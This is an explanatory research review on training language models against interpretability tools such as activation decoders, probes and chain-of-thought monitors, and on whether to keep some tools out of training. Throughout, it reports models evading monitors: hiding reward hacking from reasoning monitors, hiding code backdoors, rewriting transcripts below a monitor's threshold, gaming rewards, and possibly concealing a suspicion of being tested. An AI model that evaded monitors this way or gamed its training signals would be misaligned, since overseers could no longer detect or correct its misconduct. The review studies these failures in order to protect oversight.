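Dingeto tried to improve grounding in the released Qwen decoder by rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on. An audit had found only about 2% of the decoder's specific claims to be grounded. Two training methods both raised the grounding reward, but the rate in the separate audit did not change detectably, going from 2.1% to 2.5% with one method and to 2.0% with the other. The decoder had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

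Bazzani and Mossing found a slower form of the same problem. They followed 12 training runs, covering four versions of the decoder, for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every auditing score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the decoders became worse at naming the method Qwen might have used to solve a mathematics problem and at revealing when a book was written. A description has limited room, so details that help the reconstructor may push out details that would help an auditor. Other abilities, such as naming a secret word, kept improving for most of the training, so no single stopping point was best for everything.

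One version of the decoder, which received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary decoder. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, against about 80% for the full decoder. Copying the text can therefore earn much of the reward without telling a reader of the transcript anything new. Bazzani and Mossing didn't find that copying had lowered the auditing scores much so far.

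Using a factuality judge throughout training made the decoder's output vague. The researchers largely avoided this by using the judge only in a short final phase, but that phase also made the decoder less likely to mention concepts they had injected into the activations. This may be because the judge rewarded claims supported by the text, and an injected concept has no such support. A suspicion that the model never voices has little support in the text either, so the decoder might also become less likely to mention it.

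Rewarding the decoder for the right kind of content can help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave decoders a bonus for naming the secret word in six of their Taboo models, then tested them on other models with other words. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the correct word rose from 9% to 36%, while wrong secret words stayed rare. However, words to do with hiding something became less common by an average of nine percentage points, so the decoder had become somewhat worse at reporting that there was a secret. With Gemma, the improvement was much smaller and the words about hiding became more common, so the tradeoff isn't inevitable.

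### When training changes the model to suit the tool

Training can also change the model under study. In the simplest version, which Dingeto tested, training moves a model's activations towards the decoder's reconstruction of them. The two then agree better, but the reconstruction contains only what the decoder recovered, so the training removes everything else from the activations. Freshly trained probes could no longer recover the story's details at any strength of this training, although the model predicted text as well as before. No map can restore those details, because the activations no longer contain them.

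Developers more often want to reduce a particular score, such as a probe's score for dishonesty. They can do this by computing a gradient through the probe, which measures how each of the model's weights affects the score. For a linear probe, the score falls fastest when the activations move directly against the probe's weight vector w, so each update pushes them in that direction. Whether the behaviour also changes depends on how closely it is tied to that direction.

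Training against a frozen probe may hardly change the model's behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that in experiments on harmful requests, the probe loss fell to zero while the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probe after every model update worked better. The researchers ran the same labelled examples through the updated model and adjusted the probe's weights, so the model could no longer reduce the loss just by crossing a fixed boundary.

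Refitted probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. Its score on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe at each layer and to 0.75 with several. The researchers chose the version of each model that scored highest on these prompts without losing much general ability, which probably inflates the results a little. With 100 prompts, chance would typically move a score by 0.04 or 0.05, far less than the improvement.

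New probes fitted to the trained models distinguished honest from dishonest examples with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, almost the same as before training. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can train on a probe and keep the property readable. But the examples came from the same collection of instructed lies that the researchers used for training, so the result is weaker evidence about the lies that the trained model still told under pressure on MASK.

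Refitting a probe also requires labels that stay correct as the model changes. If someone instructed a model to tell the lie in an example, the label is still correct after training. But a label like "the model suspected a test here" describes only one version of the model, and refitting on it later could train the probe to detect a suspicion the model no longer has.

A model can also get a low probe score without giving a good answer. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for "bomb" chicken fajitas, and others often produced disrupted text. The honesty experiments didn't have this problem, and the model usually challenged the false premise or admitted what it had concealed.

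### Scores used only to choose answers

A probe's score can instead serve as a reward or a label, with no gradient passing through the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training.

For DPO, the original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and a probe chose the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. In the comparison run, an ordinary text classifier chose them. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with or without a penalty that sent a gradient through a frozen probe. The last three columns of the table give AUCs on the trained model's activations for probes used in training, probes kept out of training, and probes fitted afterwards.

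| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of the replies were toxic. DPO with probe labels lowered that share without making the probes much less accurate. Surprisingly, training on the text classifier's labels reduced the probes' accuracy more than training on the probes' own labels did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer answers by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes detect. The training probe may have stayed accurate for a simpler reason. The original model's activations determined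 every label before training began, so changing those features couldn't have given the model any advantage.

The gradient penalty barely reduced toxicity and slightly weakened the probe it used, though new probes restored the lost performance. These differences all come from a single run of a one-billion-parameter model, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy. Toxicity is also visible in the text, which makes it much easier to check than a false report about an internal state.

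Other work they review shows that models have learned to reduce what some activation monitors detect when rewarded for doing so. Something similar had already happened with written reasoning. According to Dingeto, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning led it to hide its reward hacking rather than become honest.

### Rewards read from a frozen copy

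One way to relieve this pressure is to run the probe only on a frozen copy of the model, as Cundy and Gleave did. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* points out that the trained model then can't raise its reward by shifting its own activations. It can still learn to produce text that the probe scores incorrectly.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, first checked claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and those scores formed part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

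The headline result is 58% fewer false claims, but most of that reduction requires the probes to be running when the model answers a user. About 10 of the 58 points come from the model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 come from the model writing more carefully after a correction is inserted into its answer, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. This result also involves sampling 32 possible corrections each time and using the probes to pick the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model already made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

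Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search, the grader they imitated. The probes also seem to have kept working after training. When the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the selected corrections were about as successful as when the probes read the frozen copy. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less.

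Prasad and colleagues think learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, but accept that this could change with further training. Their evaluation also reused the grading system that supplied the probes' labels. If Gemini makes a certain kind of mistake, the probes could learn it, the training could reward it and the evaluation could miss it. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

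A readout can also correct a reward instead of replacing it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract a score s for an unwanted trait from the ordinary reward r,

r′ = r − λs,

where λ sets the size of the correction. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data, and this correction substantially reduced how often the model showed them. It is useful when the labels reward something by accident, for instance if a judge of confessions prefers confident ones. But the model now earns more by lowering s, so errors in the trait score also affect what it learns.

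### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto takes a different approach called RECAP, which trains the model to keep chosen information readable. Small linear classifiers, or heads, read the model's activations during training and predict facts that the researcher can check in the text. The training minimises

L = L_text + w·L_heads,

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the heads' prediction error and w is its weight. Because outside facts determine the right answers, the model can't satisfy the heads by agreeing with a mistaken tool.

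In the small story models, fresh probes could then read the chosen details perfectly. New decoders trained on those models stated the details truthfully almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The method worked less completely on Pythia-160M, a very small ordinary pretrained model, where the heads had to predict which of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. Fresh probes achieved AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. A new decoder named such words correctly 44 to 46% of the time, compared with at most 6% without the heads, but it was still less reliable than the probe.

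The model's loss rose by about 0.010 nats per token, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. This increase is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token, or about 13 to 18% less probability.

Even this method produced an example of Goodhart's law. Most of the 512 words are absent from any given passage, so the heads in the first version lowered their loss by always predicting "absent", but fresh probes recovered no additional information. Dingeto found the problem only because the tests used separate probes instead of the heads. Giving more weight to the words that were present solved it.

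The readability also disappears when training continues without the heads. Most of the advantage was gone within 250 steps, and by 2,000 steps fresh probes performed almost as they did on the untreated model. This is worse than ordinary drift, because realignment can't restore information that even a new probe can't read. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of the benefit, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 for two groups of words.

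A model may also store a fact without using it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen information, the model's behaviour barely changed. This limits how much RECAP could help with the Kyle question. A developer couldn't train a head to predict the model's suspicions, because nobody has an outside record of them. The developer could train a head to predict which episodes are staged, because the developer knows that. But this training would encourage the model to represent an episode as staged even if it would never have noticed otherwise, so a probe reading on the Kyle emails would no longer be good evidence that the model had become suspicious by itself.

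## Whether some interpretability tools should be kept out of training

If training can spoil a readout, developers could use interpretability tools only for checking and never train on them, or they could train on some tools and hold others back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts a 2022 warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. The dispute over training on such tools covers probes, activation decoders and monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT).

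### A rule against training on the technique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He describes a model that produces an output X by some method M, which people can analyse with a technique T. He argues that developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to detect misbehaviour. If they train on T, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer detect the misbehaviour they most need to see.

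The post draws on an OpenAI experiment. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could catch a stronger model's reward hacking by reading the stronger model's reasoning. When they trained the stronger model against this monitor, it learned to hide the cheating. But the monitor in those training runs couldn't see the model's tool calls or code edits. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports an objection from Josh Levy, who argues that this made hiding the easiest option, because the model only had to clean up its reasoning and could go on cheating in its actions. If the monitor had seen both the reasoning and the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating.

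Training only on outputs doesn't fully protect the reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training against a monitor can distort reasoning the monitor never sees. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. X and M are therefore less separate than the rule implies.

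In the Kyle case, the denial is X, the activations are M and the decoder is T. A developer who uses the decoder to label the denial trains the model on X, but with a label from T. Under the wording of the rule, this counts as training on T. The reason for the rule applies less strongly if the developer decodes the episode once and keeps the label, because the model can't increase its reward by changing its activations. If the developer takes a new reading after every update and rewards the model accordingly, changing its activations can increase its reward.

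Training a model on a decoder's labels can make the decoder less useful for checking the model's answers, even if the labels are fixed. Before training, agreement between the model's answer and the decoder's output is evidence that both are correct, because neither has influenced the other. After training, agreement on similar episodes may only mean that the model has learned to reproduce the decoder's labels.

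### The burden of proof

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied in February 2026 that research on using internals in training is reasonable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him pointing out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for the behaviour developers want. He sees no fundamental reason why developers may train on outputs but not on internals. Internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. In the Kyle case, if the model refrained from blackmail only because it suspected it was being watched, a grade based on its conduct would still reward it.

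Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, thinks training on internals differs from training on outputs because a developer needs a detector that training hasn't touched. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning behind it, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. After training on the activations, the developer has no deeper level to check, so if the signs of misconduct disappear, the model may just have hidden them.

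Nanda answers that interpretability isn't a single technique. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles might still work, and a probe for one concept might fail while others keep working. He also argues that breaking a tool matters only if the tool was useful, and that researchers hadn't yet shown that internals matter for much besides detecting misuse. That last point is weaker now. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026, tools that translate activations into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production.

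Schoen is also worried because he expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone proves that it causes hiding. He thinks they should have to show beforehand that it doesn't. Critics of Goodfire have a similar complaint. They fear that it will sell leading developers methods for training on internals, and that this training will make the tools needed for testing unreliable. Goodfire argues that interpretability can help people design what a model learns, provided that the method doesn't work against the training process. In July 2026, it announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and described using it to reproduce the probe-based rewards of Prasad and colleagues.

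*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) defends that work by pointing to its safeguards. The researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model and deliberately kept them simple. They also multiplied the probe's reward by another model's scores for whether the answer was legible and on topic, so muddled or evasive text earned less. These precautions are sensible, but the work also had a source of correct labels, because a grader could check the factual claims on the web. A probe for suspicion would have no such source, so the method's success with false claims is little evidence that it would work for the Kyle denial.

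### What the training signal can change

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Zvi about language models but defends a narrower possibility in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). His example is compassion. A person can feel good on learning that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must respond to a belief. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain updates beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and separately updates desires in response to rewards. The reward can therefore change what the person wants without directly rewriting the belief that triggered it.

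In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes accepts that this arrangement can still go wrong. If a system happens to try a form of deception that a probe misses, the reward will make it do the same again. But the reward wouldn't directly create such a plan if none existed.

An ordinary language model has no such separation, because training on an answer can change any of the weights that produce its activations. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which confines certain updates to chosen weights, though nobody knows whether a model has separate weights for beliefs and desires. The masked adapter that Dietz and colleagues tested comes closer to what Byrnes describes. With it, a developer could train the report on the Kyle episode without changing the decoder's input activations, though with some loss of accuracy.

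Reinforcement learning offers a weaker kind of separation. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes the argument from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by Taufeeque and colleagues. In policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, training moves the weights in the direction

E[A(y) ∇ log π(y|x)],

where y is an answer the model has written to prompt x, A(y) is its advantage, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely. A penalty from a probe lowers A(y) for answers that trigger it. It doesn't affect the other term, so the update contains no instruction to write the same answer with different activations. A loss that computes a gradient through the probe contains exactly that instruction.

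This is only partial protection, because monitors of written reasoning also act through the reward alone, and models have learned to evade them. Taufeeque and colleagues studied models that could pass coding tests by hardcoding the expected results. Some learned to write text that a probe failed to flag even when the original model processed it, for instance by presenting the hardcoding as good engineering. When the KL penalty and the penalty for triggering the probe were both high enough, the models became honest and passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat.

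Training also changed the activations as a side effect. In one setting, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while the share of responses that endorsed hardcoding rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models may have learned to represent hardcoding as acceptable, and so no longer as deception. A new probe trained on examples of the task still detected hardcoding perfectly.

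The same drift occurred without a probe penalty, and adding the penalty didn't increase it. Keeping a tool out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards. The developer has to test a held-out tool on known cases before relying on it, and there are hardly any known cases of unspoken suspicion.

### When honesty is easier than evasion

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes another experiment, in which Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe didn't flag. About 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so training must have changed the activations as well as the text. The models had no honest way to earn the reward. Some researchers conclude that the danger of training on a readout depends on whether fooling the readout is harder than giving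 up the misconduct.

A study of programming problems supports this view. The model had access to the function that graded its work, and the researchers reduced its reward when a probe flagged cheating. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet reward hacking disappeared in every run. This penalty worked better than one based on true labels for cheating, with errors added to reduce their accuracy to 90%. The researchers suspect that the probe also picked up early signs of cheating. The result is encouraging, although they saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs.

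Using several monitors can make evasion harder still. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor read only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When it faced both monitors, it couldn't use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the second one. The post suggests that with sufficiently varied monitors, good behaviour may be the easiest thing for a model to learn. Both monitors read text, however, so the experiment doesn't show that several tools that read activations would be equally hard to fool.

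The same post also discusses work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who divide training signals for written reasoning into those that agree with the reward for the output, are unrelated to it, or conflict with it. Only the conflicting signals made the reasoning harder to monitor. For example, rewarding a model for cheating while penalising any mention of cheating teaches it to cheat without mentioning it.

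If the developer rewards an admission in the Kyle case and nothing else in training rewards a denial, the rewards conflict little. The model can earn the reward by saying yes, which is far easier than changing its activations to fool a decoder. But a model that suspected nothing can say yes just as easily. By this standard, using a readout to label the denial carries a low risk of teaching the model to hide its suspicion and a high risk of teaching it to confess falsely.

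Others would allow training on interpretability only once, at the end, with no capability training afterwards. They compare repeated rounds to natural selection. Capability training produces new kinds of misconduct, interpretability training removes the visible ones, and over many rounds only well-hidden ones survive. They would also keep a copy of the model from before the interpretability training and run the safety tests on that copy.

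A single stage of reinforcement learning already involves many such rounds, since the model writes answers, training selects among them and the model writes more. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell undetected lies within one such stage. More training may also follow the last stage, because developers use transcripts from one model to train the next. Keeping the earlier version is still good advice. In the Kyle case, it would preserve a model whose activations the original decoder was trained to read.

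### Training on some tools and holding out others

Most people in this dispute could accept a compromise in which developers train on some tools and reserve others for testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI risk, gives a strict version in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on reasoning. However, he insists that developers keep at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He thinks written reasoning is the best candidate for this test.

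*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reaches a compatible conclusion, that probes make better training signals than monitors of reasoning. A developer can hold out probes fitted on other data or layers and fit new ones after training, but no monitor of the reasoning can find a thought that training has removed from it. This argument is sensible in general, but it doesn't help with Kyle, where the reasoning never mentioned a test. The held-out tool would have to read activations too, which would make it more similar to the decoder that supplied the label than a reasoning monitor would be.

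Keeping a tool out of training is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the tool used in training. Suppose that two tools each miss 20 of 100 lies, and that training on the first removes every lie it catches, leaving 20. The second tool catches 16 of those 20 if the tools' errors are independent, but only 5 if it also misses the other 15.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
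| Lies that both tools miss, out of 100 | 4 | 15 |
| Remaining lies that the held-out tool catches | 80% | 25% |
| Chance that an answer it clears is honest | 83% | 56% |

The last row assumes that half of the trained model's answers are honest and that the held-out tool clears 95% of those. Without the tool, the chance that an answer is honest would be 50%, so a tool with shared errors adds very little. Before training, both tools would have caught 80% of lies whether or not they shared errors, so a developer who looked only at their accuracy would have noticed no difference.

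Tools can also be correlated if training on one makes both worse. Testing them on known lies beforehand won't reveal this, so the developer would have to train a trial model on one tool and check whether the other gets worse. Nanda expected that refitting a probe throughout training would make it more effective but leave a model that was hard to probe at all. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports only the first part, since new probes still worked in its experiments, at least on instructed lies.

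Shared errors can hide false confessions as well as lies. If the decoder was wrong about Kyle, training would have produced a false confession, and a second decoder that made the same mistake would appear to confirm it. A probe fitted to the first decoder's labels would be an even worse check.

A held-out tool also becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to reject a model and try again. If every attempt produces a deceptive model with an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this to running many statistical tests and reporting the one that succeeds. He suggests examining models more strictly after more rounds of adjustment.

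The same post says that training on every available detector could be worth considering if they are varied enough, though it would be better to keep some back. Schoen replies that a developer without a held-out test can't tell whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. That objection seems right. Arguments about which outcome is easier to learn can give the developer reason to expect one of them, but the developer still has to check which one occurred.

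### What developers disclose

In its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it doesn't train against monitoring of written reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. First, some of the fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, which Anthropic had selected using filters that could see the reasoning. Second, a technical error let the code that calculates rewards see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic thinks this may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

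Anthropic divides its safety work much as machine learning researchers split data, with monitoring and audits held out as a test set. When these reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third, separate source. The fixes for blackmail, which the Kyle scenario tests for, took several months and used data very unlike the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that the audits still influence training indirectly. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their decoder in the audit of Opus 4.6, and its descriptions led them to the faulty data behind the Russian replies.

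Anthropic also tested its training monitor against deliberate evasion by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1 to 60%, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor, but the result shows why it shouldn't start training against it.

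Some of Anthropic's training does concern self-reports. Anthropic added environments in which the transcript already contains misconduct and the model learns to admit what went wrong. The developers put the misconduct there, so they know the right answer without an interpretability readout.

Developers have sometimes trained on signals they intended to keep separate. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research points out that the error in Mythos Preview also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that there had been a separate, smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding the smaller error.

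OpenAI has had a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in a small fraction of those episodes the model mentioned a misaligned goal and the grader marked it down. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its average monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

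OpenAI also deliberately trains on written reasoning in one stage of deliberative alignment, its method for teaching models to reason about safety rules. In that stage, the model imitates reasoning and answers that follow the rules. In the later reinforcement learning stage, according to OpenAI's original description, the judge has no access to the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". The recommendation is voluntary.

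Developers have more reason to use activation tools as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore made it a priority to monitor for unspoken misconduct, though it doesn't yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Training on those tools would risk undermining a check that Anthropic already uses and expects to need more.

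The wording of the April report on Mythos Preview leaves some doubt about whether using a decoder to label a self-report would count as training against activation monitoring. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed whether it has used decoders this way for later models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to have disclosed whether they use activation readouts to label or score training data for their main models.
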